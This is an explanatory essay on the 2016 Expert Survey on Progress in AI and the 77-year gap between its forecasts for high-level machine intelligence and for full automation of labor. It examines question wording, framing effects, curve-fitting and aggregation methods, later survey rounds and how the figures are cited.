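# The gap between "high-level machine intelligence" and "full automation of labor" forecasts in the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI

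## The 2016 survey and its two questions about human-level AI

In 2016 Katja Grace and four colleagues asked machine learning researchers when machines would do "every task" better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast was a 50% chance within 45 years. Other researchers from the same pool were asked when machines could do the same for "all occupations", and their combined forecast was a 50% chance within 122 years.

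Both figures come from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI. Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran it with Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans, who held posts at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Yale, or both. The paper reporting the results, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, appeared as a preprint in May 2017 and in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in July 2018, with the two figures unchanged.

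In the journal version, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2018) describe the population as everyone who had published at the 2015 meetings of two leading AI conferences, NIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems, since renamed NeurIPS) and ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning). They contacted 1,634 authors, and 352 of them, or 21%, responded between 3 May and 28 June 2016. The team offered payment for completing the online survey, which took about twelve minutes. The invitation did not mention the subject, because people with strong views on the future of AI might otherwise have been keener to reply. The team also compared 406 respondents (they do not explain why this count exceeds 352) with a random sample of 399 people who had not replied. They called the differences small, though respondents had spent 8.6 years in the field on average and non-respondents 11.1. An unrepresentative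 sample could shift both forecasts, but it could hardly explain the 77-year gap between them, since both questions went to people from the same pool.

The surveyors intended both questions to measure the same thing. According to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), the page on which the group published fuller results, they wanted forecasts of "something like human-level AI" and asked in several ways because they did not know which biases each wording would introduce. They asked directly about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and they asked about full automation of labor (FAOL) at the end of the occupations block, a series of questions about particular jobs. They also used an indirect method from the economist Robin Hanson. Each respondent estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own subfield had covered during their time in it, and the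 surveyors extrapolated from that.

### The wording

The text of both questions is in AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, an export from the survey software.

| | HLMI question | Occupations block |
|---|---|---|
| The event | "unaided machines can accomplish every task" | "all occupations are fully automatable" |
| The standard | "better and more cheaply than human workers" | the same words |
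| What to ignore | aspects of tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service | the same, for occupations |
| Feasibility | "Think feasibility, not adoption" | the same, with a reminder partway through |
| Science | respondents assume no major disruption | no such instruction |
| Status of the machines | "HLMI existing" | machines "could be built" |
| Questions just before, within the block | none | four named jobs, then one of the respondent's choosing |

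The two questions have much in common. Both groups read the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption," which meant they should consider whether machines could do the work, not whether any employer would use them for it. By that standard, an occupation could be fully automatable while millions of people still earned a living in it. Respondents were also to ignore cases like jury service, where a court could insist on a human being even if a machine weighed evidence better than any juror.

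In a separate set of questions about narrow tasks, such as folding laundry, the surveyors called a task feasible if a top lab could implement it in under a year if it chose to. They gave no such definition for HLMI or FAOL, so respondents had to decide for themselves what "feasibility" meant.

The questions also use different verbs. Respondents gave the probability of HLMI "existing", whereas full automation requires only that machines "could be built" for any given occupation. If engineers knew how to make a robot surgeon but had not yet made one, that would satisfy the second wording but perhaps not the first. The distinction is less clear given the feasibility instruction and an earlier sentence in the occupations block, which refers to machines that "can accomplish" the job. Taken literally, the difference in wording makes full automation easier to achieve and should bring its date forward.

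The instruction about science has the opposite effect. Only the people asked about HLMI had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", so only the forecasts about occupations have to allow for wars, collapses or anything else that might stop research.

In their definition of full automation, the surveyors used the phrase "the task" for whichever occupation the machines would be able to take over. Whoever drafted the definition evidently thought of a job as one large task, and the logical relation between the two questions depends on seeing jobs that way.

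### The occupations block, step by step

Respondents who received the occupations block answered questions about individual jobs before they were asked about full automation of labor. They first read what it means for a single occupation to be fully automatable, then gave forecasts for four present-day jobs in one grid: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. Next they named an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last to become fully automatable. The surveyors then repeated the reminder about feasibility, and respondents forecast a date for the job they had named. After that, they read the definition of full automation of labor and forecast when it would happen.

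Before reaching the full automation question, respondents had made five forecasts about particular occupations, the last one chosen for its difficulty. Those who got the HLMI question answered it right after reading its definition. Both blocks are labeled "1 of 7" in the printout, so each came first for the people who saw it. A few randomly selected respondents in each group also got an optional box to explain how they had understood the questions.

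### Two ways of asking for a date

A respondent's forecast for an event can be drawn as a curve showing the probability that it will have happened by each year. The surveyors asked for three points on that curve. In the fixed-probabilities form, they gave probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and asked how many years it would take to reach each. In the fixed-years form, they gave the years and asked for the probabilities. AI Impacts split the respondents in half between the two forms for both the HLMI question and the occupations block.

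The sources differ on which years the surveyors used. In the printout, the HLMI question has 10, 20 and 40 years, and the occupations block has 10, 20 and 50. AI Impacts attributed the 40 to a typo. The appendix of the journal paper lists 10, 25 and 50, which matches neither block. The printout is more reliable because the survey software produced it and the published answers to the HLMI question also have the 40-year label. Whichever list is right, nobody who answered in the fixed-years form gave a probability for any date more than 50 years away.

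The fixed-probabilities form has a smaller mismatch. The occupations block labels its percentages "small chance", "even chance" and "high chance", while the HLMI question gives only the percentages.

A consistent forecaster would give answers on the same curve in either form. Grace and colleagues therefore call the two forms "logically equivalent", except that they sample different points. But they found that respondents gave later forecasts when the surveyors fixed the years. The survey therefore has at least one clear framing effect, a difference in answers caused by how a question is posed rather than by its content.

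### Why "every task" and not "most professions"

The term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) is older than the survey. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), by the philosophers Müller and Bostrom, reported on a poll they ran in 2012 and 2013, to which 170 of about 550 people in four groups responded. They coined the term to avoid the associations of "artificial general intelligence", and defined HLMI as a machine intelligence able to do "most human professions" at least as well as "a typical human". The clause about undisrupted science and the practice of asking for dates at 10%, 50% and 90% probability also come from their questionnaire.

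They wrote that, in hindsight, it might have been better to specify what "most" meant in the definition, since most professions are not the same as the professions most people work in. One expert replied that he or she could not say what a "typical human" was.

Grace's team kept the name "high-level machine intelligence" but defined it more strictly. The older definition required machines to match a typical human in most professions, while the new one required them to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Grace (2017) gave part of the reason in *Some survey results!*, a blog post published shortly after the preprint. The team feared that people had taken the older definition to mean a fairly low level of performance. Other things equal, a stricter definition should produce later forecasts, and Grace and colleagues warned readers to expect earlier dates from previous surveys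 for that reason alone.

The 2016 definition is arguably looser in one respect. Müller and Bostrom described a single machine intelligence that could do most professions, whereas the 2016 definition uses the plural "machines", so a thousand specialized systems that together covered every task would seem to qualify. The same is true of full automation of labor. Neither event requires a single general-purpose system, so a difference in required generality cannot explain the gap between the forecasts.

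The change also removed the reference to jobs from the main question. Müller and Bostrom had asked about professions, whereas the 2016 HLMI question was about tasks. Only respondents given the occupations block were asked about jobs.

### The implication and its premise

Suppose that every occupation is either a task or a bundle of tasks. Then on the day machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, they can do every occupation better and more cheaply too. Full automation has arrived that day, if it had not arrived already. There is no possible future with HLMI and without FAOL, and a consistent forecaster has to hold, for any year t, that

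P(FAOL by year t) ≥ P(HLMI by year t).

The curve for full automation can never be below the curve for HLMI, so it must reach 50% at the same time or sooner. It could well be sooner, because some tasks may not be part of any job. If this inequality holds for each person, it also holds for the mean of their curves, which is the survey's aggregate forecast, and two randomly chosen groups should differ only by chance. On this argument, the 45-year forecast for HLMI should have been roughly the upper limit for full automation.

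The occupations block sets an upper bound on P(FAOL by year t). Full automation requires every occupation to be automated, so it can be no more likely by a given year than the automation of any single occupation, such as truck driver, surgeon or AI researcher. Together, the two inequalities mean that HLMI should come no earlier than the automation of AI research. AI Impacts pointed out that respondents broke this rule as well, placing HLMI ahead of the automation of their own job.

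The clause about science slightly loosens the first inequality, because HLMI forecasts assume that research continues without major disruption and forecasts of full automation do not. A respondent who puts the chance of such a disruption at q can, without inconsistency, give a forecast for full automation as low as (1 − q) times their forecast for HLMI. For example, if they give HLMI a 50% chance by some year and disruption a 20% chance, their forecast for full automation by that year can be as low as 40%.

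The rest of the argument depends on the premise about tasks and occupations, and Grace and colleagues have stated the conclusion with varying confidence. In the paper, they call the question about full automation only "logically similar" to the one about HLMI, a weaker phrase than the "logically equivalent" they use for the two ways of asking for a date. Grace went further in her blog post, where she wrote that full automation is "logically required to be before HLMI", a claim that also appears on the results page. In a parenthesis in the post, she included the premise that all human occupations are "presumably a subset of all tasks".

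A former AI Impacts employee reports in *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* that Grace originally meant "task" very broadly, so that an occupation would count as one complicated task. On that reading, machines that beat people at every task also beat them at every occupation. Labor economists often treat an occupation as a collection of tasks instead. For example, Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, build a model in which "occupations bundle multiple tasks". On this view, machines that beat people at each piece of a job must also beat them at the whole job only if deciding what to do next and fitting the pieces together also count as tasks.

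Someone who takes "task" to mean something narrow and well specified will not accept that step. As the former employee notes, an occupation may also include responsibilities too broad or vague to be called tasks. A machine could then do every task and still fail at some jobs, so a forecaster could predict that full automation will come after HLMI without contradiction.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a preprint about a later round of the survey, is more careful and calls the relationship between tasks and occupations "debatable". The journal version of October 2025, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, drops that word and says instead that participants may "think of these as less closely connected". Both versions say that achieving HLMI seems either to imply that full automation has already happened or to "suggest being close". The second,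 weaker claim leaves open which comes first, but it still gives no reason to expect them decades apart.

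## How respondents were divided and what each group answered

Each respondent was randomly assigned either the HLMI question or the occupations block, and most got the HLMI question. In the 2018 paper, Grace and colleagues say only that "a subset" got the question about full automation of labor. In an appendix to the 2025 journal paper on the later surveys, Grace and colleagues list 259 responses for HLMI and 97 for full automation, including invalid answers that the team later removed. These add up to 356, four more than the 352 respondents reported in the 2018 paper, and the difference is not explained in either paper.

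The survey randomly split each group again between the two question forms, so each median answer on HLMI comes from about 130 people and each one on full automation from fewer than 50. The questionnaire printout from AI Impacts lacks part of the randomization logic, so the intended odds of the first split are unknown, but the counts suggest that a little over a quarter of respondents got the occupations block.

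The surveyors assigned questions at random, so apart from chance differences the groups had the same mix of seniority, nationality and opinion. The gap in their forecasts therefore comes from what they read, not from more skeptical researchers answering the question about jobs. Because the surveyors randomized whole blocks of questions, any difference between the blocks could have caused the gap. The occupations group saw a different definition, was not told to assume that science would continue undisrupted, and had already made forecasts for five jobs.

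No respondent gave a date for both events, so the survey cannot show that any particular person held contradictory views. Some might have noticed the conflict and adjusted their answers if they had seen both questions. The evidence shows only that, as a group, the researchers asked about high-level machine intelligence would on average have given much later dates if they had been asked about full automation of labor instead.

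### The aggregate forecasts and the median answers

In the 2018 paper, the aggregate forecast for HLMI reaches a 10% probability after 9 years and 50% after 45 years. The forecast for full automation reaches 10% after 20 years and 50% after 122 years. The gap is therefore 11 years at 10% probability and 77 years at 50%.

The 45-year and 122-year forecasts are the points where the averaged curves reach 50% probability, so they may differ from the median of the respondents' individual answers. AI Impacts published those medians separately.

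| Median answer | Years to 10% | Years to 50% | Years to 90% | Chance in 10 years | Chance in 20 years | Chance in 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 15 | 40 | 100 | 1% | 10% | 30% (in 40 years) |
| Full automation of labor | 50 | 90 | 200 | 0% | 0.01% | 3% |
| Late job named by the respondent | 50 | 100 | 200 | 0% | 0% | 3.5% |
| AI researcher | 25 | 50 | 100 | 0% | 1% | 10% |
| Surgeon | 10 | 30 | 50 | 5% | 20% | 50% |
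| Truck driver | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50% | 75% | 95% |
| Retail salesperson | 5 | 13.5 | 20 | 30% | 60% | 91.5% |

In the fixed-probabilities form, the median time given for a 50% chance was 40 years for HLMI and 90 years for full automation. This 50-year gap is smaller than the 77-year gap in the headline figures but still very large.

In the fixed-years form, the median chance within 20 years was 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for full automation. AI Impacts describes this as a factor of a thousand. That ratio is fragile because it depends on the answers of one or two people near the middle of a small group. If the median for full automation had been 0.1%, the factor would have been a hundred, and if it had been zero, there would be no ratio. The more reliable finding is that the median chance within 20 years was modest for HLMI and practically zero for full automation.

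The longest date was 40 years in the HLMI question and 50 years in the occupations block, which makes the contrast look smaller than it is. The chance that something has happened cannot fall as time passes, so people who gave HLMI 30% by year 40 would have had to give it at least 30% by year 50, compared with the 3% given for full automation by that year.

The respondents who answered the occupations block were not skeptical about machines in general. In the fixed-probabilities form, their median answers gave truck driving a 50% chance of being fully automatable within 10 years and surgery the same chance within 30. They gave much later dates only for AI research, for the job they had themselves named as likely to be automated late, and for all jobs together.

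The same people forecast the individual jobs and full automation, so their answers can be checked against the rule that full automation cannot come before the automation of any single job. If every respondent had followed this rule, the median for full automation would have been at least as late as the median for the late job. Instead, the median was 90 years for full automation and 100 years for the late job. At least a few respondents therefore broke the rule, unless the two medians come from slightly different sets of people because some skipped a question. The discrepancy is small compared with the gap between full automation and HLMI, but it suggests that some people did not base their full automation date on the job they had just considered.

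### How much the form of the question mattered

Respondents asked when HLMI would have a 50% chance gave a median answer of 40 years, while those asked for the chance of HLMI in 40 years gave a median of 30%. Grace and colleagues also ran a regression on the individual HLMI forecasts, controlling for region, seniority, citations and gender. The first form of the question, called fixed-probabilities, was associated with forecasts about 29% shorter than the fixed-years form (coefficient −0.34 on the logarithm of the number of years, p = 0.044).

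The form of the question made a larger difference for some occupations. For AI researchers, the median answer in the fixed-probabilities form was a 50% chance of automation within 50 years, while the median among the half of the group given the other form was 10% by that date. For surgeons, the median answers reached a 50% chance at 30 years in one form and 50 years in the other.

The form of the question cannot explain the gap between the HLMI and full automation forecasts. The surveyors split the respondents for each event evenly between the two forms, and the fixed-years form led to later forecasts for both events. The gap also appears within each form, and different people answered each one.

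### From three answers to one curve

To get from individual answers to the headline figures, Grace and colleagues first drew a curve for each respondent. They used the gamma distribution, a standard family of curves for waiting times, in which the probability that the event has happened by year t is

F(t) = [1 / (Γ(k) θ^k)] × ∫₀ᵗ x^(k−1) e^(−x/θ) dx.

The curve has two adjustable numbers, the shape k and the scale θ. The shape determines how the probability builds up. With k = 1, the event has the same chance of arriving each year if it has not already arrived. With a larger k, the curve stays near zero for a while and then climbs. The scale stretches the curve along the time axis, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability equal 1.

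For each person, the team chose the k and θ that best fit the curve to the person's three points by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared differences between the probabilities at those points and the curve's height at the same dates. They then averaged the heights of all the curves for every future year. The result is the aggregate forecast, and its 50% point is the year in which that average reaches 50%.

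A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it can match any two of a respondent's three answers but usually not all three. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) examined the fits for the 2023 round of the survey. One respondent had given a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. When he replaced the gamma curves with ones that matched every answer exactly, the aggregate results hardly changed. Poor individual fits are therefore unlikely to have produced the gap in 2016, unless they were much worse in that round.

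The averaging has a greater effect, and a small invented example shows how it works. Suppose three people forecast the same event, and their curves reach 50% after 20, 40 and 400 years. Let all three be exponential curves, which are gamma curves with shape 1. A curve of this kind with its 50% point at m years has the formula

F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/m).

After 51 years, the three curves are at about 83%, 59% and 8%. Their mean is 50%, so the aggregate forecast is about 51 years. The median answer is 40 years, and a plain average of the three dates would be 153 years.

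Averaging probabilities limits the influence of any one person. If the third forecaster thought the event would never happen, the 50% point would move only from 51 years to 58. But if two of the three thought so, the average could never rise above 33%, so there would be no 50% point. Very late forecasts can therefore delay the aggregate much longer when there are many of them. Many respondents gave very late dates for full automation, so the average is much more sensitive to such forecasts there than it is for HLMI.

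At early dates, averaging instead puts the aggregate above the median answer. The aggregate chance of full automation reaches 10% after 20 years. But the median answer for that date in the fixed-years form was 0.01%, and in the other form the median answer for when the chance would reach 10% was 50 years. A minority who gave much higher probabilities must have raised the average.

### Why the 122 years depends on extrapolation

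For HLMI, the last date in the fixed-years question was 40 years ahead. The cutoff matters little because the aggregate forecast reaches 50% only five years later, at 45 years. For full automation, the last date was 50 years ahead, but the aggregate forecast doesn't reach 50% until 122 years. The median respondent in the fixed-years half gave a probability of only 3% by year 50, and the rest of the rise to 50% comes from the fitted curve.

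Tiny differences between answers near zero can greatly change when a fitted curve reaches 50%. For example, a gamma curve with shape 8 almost perfectly fits answers of 0%, 0.01% and 3% for 10, 20 and 50 years, which are the median answers, and it reaches 50% after about 107 years. An exponential curve fits answers of 0.6%, 1.2% and 3%, and it reaches 50% after about 1,140 years. A respondent who gave the second set of answers would consider full automation more likely at the two earlier dates and equally likely at the third, but their curve would reach 50% about a thousand years later.

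A respondent who answers 0% for all three dates constrains the fitted curve even less, because any curve that stays at 0% for 50 years matches. Some respondents gave such answers in the 2023 round, where Adamczewski's tables show 0% at the 15th percentile even for 50 years.

The gamma curves also assume that the event will eventually happen, because they all climb to 100%, but respondents never had to accept this. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), which reports a follow-up survey from 2019, raises this problem for HLMI and notes that some people may believe it will never happen. The problem is greater for full automation, where the 50% point is so far in the future.

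Averaging over many people reduces the effect of some of these accidents, and half of the occupations group gave their own dates for a 50% chance. Even so, the 122-year figure is much less reliable than the 45-year one. There is a large gap even without it, since the differences between 40 and 90 years and between 10% and 0.01% come directly from respondents' answers.

### The gap within regions

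Where respondents had studied as undergraduates made a large difference to their forecasts, so an uneven draw of regions might in principle have mattered. Grace and colleagues give these 50% points of the averaged curves, in years from 2016:

| | Asia | Europe | North America |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 30 | plotted, no figure given | 74 |
| Full automation of labor | 104 | 131 | 169 |
| AI researcher | 109 | 80 | 124 |
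| Surgeon | 31 | 46 | 41 |
| Retail salesperson | 10 | 19 | 20 |
| Truck driver | 10 | 13 | 11 |

The gap between the HLMI and full automation forecasts is 74 years among respondents who had studied in Asia and 95 years among those who had studied in North America. An uneven regional split between the two question groups cannot explain it. Even if everyone asked about full automation had studied in Asia, where forecasts were earlier, and everyone asked about HLMI had studied in North America, the forecast for full automation would still have been 30 years later, at 104 years compared with 74 for HLMI.

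These regional figures are rough. The HLMI forecasts come from 68 people who had studied in Asia and 64 who had studied in North America. The paper does not give regional counts for the occupations block, but if its 97 people had the same regional mix as respondents overall, about 30 had studied in Asia and about 25 in North America. The column for Asia also puts full automation five years before the automation of AI researchers, which is impossible. With so few people, a few odd answers or badly fitting curves could produce that result.

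The 2018 paper gives the full sample's 50% points for three of the jobs: 2027 for truck driver, 2031 for retail salesperson and 2053 for surgeon.

### Discrepancies in the published figures

AI Impacts gives 90 years as the median answer for a 50% chance of full automation, while a table in the 2018 paper gives 100. Neither source explains the difference. Both give 50 years for a 10% chance and 200 years for a 90% chance. If 100 is correct, the median for full automation would no longer come before the median for the late job, which would remove that sign of inconsistency, and the gap with HLMI would grow from 50 years to 60.

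The calendar year given for full automation also varies. In the 2025 paper, Grace and colleagues give 2136 in the main text and 2138 in the appendix. The appendix figure is 2016 plus 122 years. The main-text figure probably comes from the abstract of the 2018 paper, which rounds 122 years to 120.

The survey's HLMI forecast has been reported as three different years. The aggregate forecast of 45 years gives 2061. The 2018 paper also uses 2057 when comparing its result with another survey, and AI Impacts explains that this is the median answer of 40 years, evidently counted from 2017. Zhang and colleagues combined the 2016 curves by a different method and got 2058.

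Later papers support the printout, not the 2018 appendix, on the dates used in the fixed-years form of the HLMI question. Zhang and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the 2016 survey, confirm the 40-year date. Grace and colleagues deliberately repeated that date in the 2022 and 2023 surveys, although it was a mistake, to keep the surveys comparable.

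## Repeat surveys, a reanalysis and which figure gets quoted

AI Impacts ran the survey again in the summer of 2022 and in October 2023 with nearly the same questions, and the gap appeared both times. In their 2025 paper on the two later rounds, Grace and colleagues combined the answers as in 2016, by averaging gamma curves, and got these 50% points:

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents to the whole survey | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
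| HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labor | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Gap in years | 75 | 104 | 69 |

The gap for 2016 is 75 years here and not 77 because the paper's main text dates full automation to 2136, not 2138.

The 2016 gap was not a chance result, although fewer than a hundred people answered the question about full automation that year. In 2023, 774 people answered it and 1,714 answered the one about HLMI. The surveyors had by then widened the pool from two publication venues to six, but authors from the four new venues held much the same opinions as the rest. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, an average of 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question in 2023 answered it, and 90% answered the most skipped question, which was about the automation of AI researchers.

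The repeat surveys do not reveal the cause of the gap. AI Impacts notes in its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) that it made some changes to the order and flow of the questions, but it kept the main differences between the two blocks, including the assumption about science and the forecasts for individual jobs. Repeating the comparison therefore measures the combined effect of those differences more precisely without separating their individual effects. Grace and colleagues write that they "do not know what accounts for this gap".

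### How far the two dates moved

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier and the full automation date moved 48 years earlier. Grace and colleagues tested both shifts using only the answers in the fixed-probabilities form. They used Yuen's test, which compares averages after trimming the most extreme answers. Neither shift appears to be due to chance (p = 0.0001 for HLMI and 0.0052 for full automation).

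The full automation forecast moved 48 years earlier and the HLMI forecast 13 years earlier, but the time remaining, counted from the date of each survey, shrank by about 35% for both. HLMI went from 37 years ahead to 24, and full automation went from 142 to 93. The gap narrowed in years because both time spans got shorter, while full automation stayed nearly four times as far away as HLMI.

The change between 2016 and 2022 does not fit that pattern, because the HLMI date moved one year earlier while the full automation date moved 28 years later. If both questions measured one belief about human-level machines, the dates should have moved together. But the 2016 figure for full automation comes from a small group and a long extrapolation, so the 28-year change could easily be noise.

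The gap at the 10% probability level hardly changed between 2016 and 2023. The 2023 aggregate forecast gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and of full automation by 2037, a gap of 10 years, compared with 11 in 2016.

AI Impacts ran a fourth round in 2024 and published the results in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The full title ends with "sooner than we thought", which suggests that at least some forecasts moved earlier again, but the group's short announcement includes no 50% date for either event.

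Machines have reached neither milestone as of late 2026, so nobody can yet score either forecast on its 50% date. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, instead scored forecasters on 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had expected slower progress than occurred. That slightly favors the earlier of the survey's two dates, though errors over 18 months are weak evidence about a forecast for the next century.

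### The answers before any averaging

In December 2024, AI Impacts published a reanalysis of the 2023 data by Adamczewski, who started with the answers as respondents had typed them. The table shows the median and the spread for two of the questions. The 15th percentile is the answer that 15% of the group gave or went below.

| 2023 answers | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
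| Years to a 50% chance, HLMI | 7 | 20 | 50 |
| Years to a 50% chance, full automation | 20 | 70 | 200 |
| Chance within 20 years, HLMI | 4% | 30% | 75% |
| Chance within 20 years, full automation | 0% | 2% | 30% |

The median date for full automation, 70 years ahead, is later than the dates that at least 85% of the HLMI group gave. A few extreme answers could not produce that difference, though they do distort the mean, which for full automation is about 784,000 years.

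By AI Impacts' figures, the 2016 medians were 40 years for high-level machine intelligence and 90 years for full automation of labor. Both had fallen by 20 years in the 2023 survey, so the gap was still 50 years. The ratio between the median probabilities of each happening within 20 years changed much more, from a thousand to one in 2016 to fifteen to one in 2023, mostly because the median for full automation rose from 0.01% to 2%.

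### Two camps on full automation

Adamczewski then read the probabilities for particular years off each respondent's fitted curve. For full automation by 2040 or 2060, a large majority of the curves gave very low probabilities, and a few gave high ones. For 2080 and 2100, the probabilities formed two large clusters, one near 0% and the other near 100%. By 2500, most were close to 100%, but a sizable minority of lower ones still held the average down. The HLMI forecasts also varied widely, but they never formed two clusters like this.

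The published date of 2116 is roughly when the confident and doubtful researchers balance out. It is not a typical researcher's forecast, since few individual curves would be near 50% at that point. The doubters also make the average rise more slowly in later years. When Adamczewski reran the original method, full automation reached 50% in 2110, slightly earlier than published, but did not reach 80% until 2843. HLMI reached 80% in 2110.

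Some of this polarization may come from the question format, if the plots combine both forms as the aggregate forecast does. In the fixed-years form, the median chance of full automation within 50 years was 10%, while in the fixed-probabilities form, the median respondent expected the chance to reach 90% within 100 years.

### Why a better curve changed so little

Adamczewski judged that the gamma curves fit more than 15% of the data extremely poorly. Besides his exact-fitting replacements, he tried other standard families of curves and a fitting rule that penalizes errors near 0% and 100% more heavily. Neither changed the aggregate forecast much.

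One likely reason the effect was so small is that the errors barely affected the 50% answers, which matter most for the headline date. When a gamma curve fit answers in the fixed-probabilities form badly, it matched two of the three closely and always missed either the 10% or the 90% answer. Adamczewski's own explanation is that most of the fits were acceptable, though he admits that he does not fully understand the small effect.

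His result shows that the gamma curve did not cause the gap, but it does not make the date of 2116 much more certain, because a flexible curve also relies on assumptions about the years after a respondent's last answer.

### One forecast from two questions

Adamczewski's most contestable proposal was to combine the two questions into a single forecast. He pooled the curves from both groups and resampled the smaller group so that each question had equal weight. Without resampling, the more numerous HLMI respondents would have pulled the result toward their earlier dates. He then took the median probability for each year, whereas Grace and colleagues had used the mean. The combined forecast reaches a probability of 20% in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103.

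The 2073 date therefore depends on the switch from mean to median as well as on the merger. Adamczewski rated the switch as having a high impact on the numbers, but he had "very low" confidence that it was an improvement. He chose the median largely for convenience, because it gives the same curve whether one combines probabilities or dates. He had moderate confidence in the merger.

He argued for merging because the definitions are similar, and if both describe one event, a summary should use all the answers. He also argued that readers will remember one number whatever the surveyors publish, and that giving them two lets them pick the one that suits them. Finally, he pointed out that Grace and colleagues already merge the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities forms, which also produce very different answers. In 2023 the 50% point for HLMI was 34 years ahead in the fixed-years form and 17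 in the fixed-probabilities form.

That last comparison is weaker than it looks, because the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities forms are about the same event by definition, while HLMI and full automation are the same event only if one accepts the premise about tasks and occupations. Adamczewski acknowledges in a footnote that the question sets differ in more than their definitions.

Respondents may well have had different events in mind. The blogger thezvi suggested in *AI Impacts Survey* that they might expect people to bar machines from at least one job, in which case a later date for full automation would not be a mistake. If some respondents were forecasting one event and some another, the median of all their answers is not a forecast of either event.

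Merging the HLMI and full-automation forecasts causes a problem even if the two events are identical. At least one group must then be badly wrong, and giving both equal weight builds that error into the result. In the 2023 survey, extrapolating from progress in respondents' own subfields gave a median of 19 years to human-level performance. That is much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for full automation, which suggests that the full-automation group may be the wrong one. This is only modest evidence, because each respondent judged a single subfield and the calculation ignored any acceleration.

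The merged curve fairly summarizes how widely the answers range, but 2073 is hard to defend as the date when researchers expect any particular event. Anyone who quotes it should also give the two original dates.

### The figure that gets quoted

Adamczewski checked which date readers were citing by looking at the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2024 preprint about the 2023 survey. Seven gave a date for at least one of the two events. Six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both, and none gave only the date for full automation. Seven articles are a small and unsystematic sample, but the imbalance is consistent with how others have presented the survey. VentureBeat, for example, reported both dates in its article on the 2023 results but put only the HLMI forecast in the headline.

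A year earlier, Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, had similarly led with the HLMI forecast of 37 years and remarked that the page was "biasedly not including" the answers about full automation. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* also omits those answers from its summary, with a note that the full automation question had received much later estimates in 2016. Both pages put the HLMI date at 2059, one year earlier than the 2025 paper does.

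It is reasonable to prefer the HLMI figure, because more than twice as many people answered that question in 2023 and its 50% point depends much less on extrapolation. But quoting only the HLMI date of 2047 makes expert opinion look far more settled than it is, because researchers from the same pool gave a date 69 years later when asked a nearly identical question.

A source can quote both dates and still misdescribe the gap. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report 2047 and 2116 in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND, and list the difference among the survey's framing effects. But they also write that full automation "requires not just capability but also economic deployment", even though the survey had told respondents to disregard adoption.

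The review also gives two definitions of HLMI. In the summary, Sarma and colleagues correctly define it as machines outperforming humans at every task. In the chapters on definitions and methods, they use the older and less demanding definition from Müller and Bostrom. They then present the 69-year gap as the difference between HLMI in that sense, which the survey didn't ask about, and full automation of labor. Defined this way, the gap is hardly puzzling, since matching a typical worker in most professions is obviously easier than beating workers in all of them and then being deployed throughout the economy.

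Sarma and colleagues disclose that language models drafted most of the review's text. They list conflated concepts among the errors they had to correct in the drafts. It is unknown whether this mix-up began in those drafts.

Mixing the definitions also hides a change in expert opinion. Müller and Bostrom's respondents, polled in 2012 and 2013, gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by around 2040 to 2050. Respondents in the 2023 survey gave a similar date, 2047, for a much harder achievement. A reader who thinks both groups were forecasting the same thing would wrongly conclude that expectations had not changed in a decade.

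## Explanations for the gap and the evidence for each

The surveyors have become less sure over time why the two forecasts differ. On the page with the 2016 results, AI Impacts gave one explanation: "Asking people about specific jobs massively changes HLMI forecasts." By the 2024 preprint, Grace and colleagues no longer claimed to know the cause and listed four possibilities. Respondents may expect a disruption to science, which only the HLMI question told them to ignore. Thinking about specific jobs may have changed their expectations. They may have counted physical work as part of an occupation but not as a task. Or they may have forecast when machines would take over the jobs, although the survey asked only when machines could.

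The ideas about physical work and adoption came from testing the questions. According to the AI Impacts FAQ, trial respondents took the survey while talking aloud about what they thought the questions meant. In the October 2025 journal version, Grace and colleagues left out both ideas without giving a reason. They kept the explanations about disruption and specific jobs, along with the possibility that participants see tasks and occupations as less closely connected. They still say they do not know what causes the gap.

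The two blocks differed in all these ways in every round, so evidence for any single cause has to come from answers to other questions.

### Researchers with no settled forecast

Perhaps most researchers have no date in mind for either event until a survey asks for one. Adamczewski raises this possibility in a footnote, granting that a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" instead of saying that experts disagree. Grace and colleagues report that only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about the timing of smarter-than-human AI. People who make up a date on the spot have little to go on except the question's wording. In the 2016 survey, as in the pilot studies, the choice between fixed years and fixed probabilities affected the answers to every forecasting question.

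Yet researchers as a group answer a given wording consistently, even if another wording would get a different answer. The survey also asked how likely it was that technological progress would speed up dramatically after HLMI. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, Grace and colleagues got the same median answers of 20% for the first two years and 80% for the first thirty.

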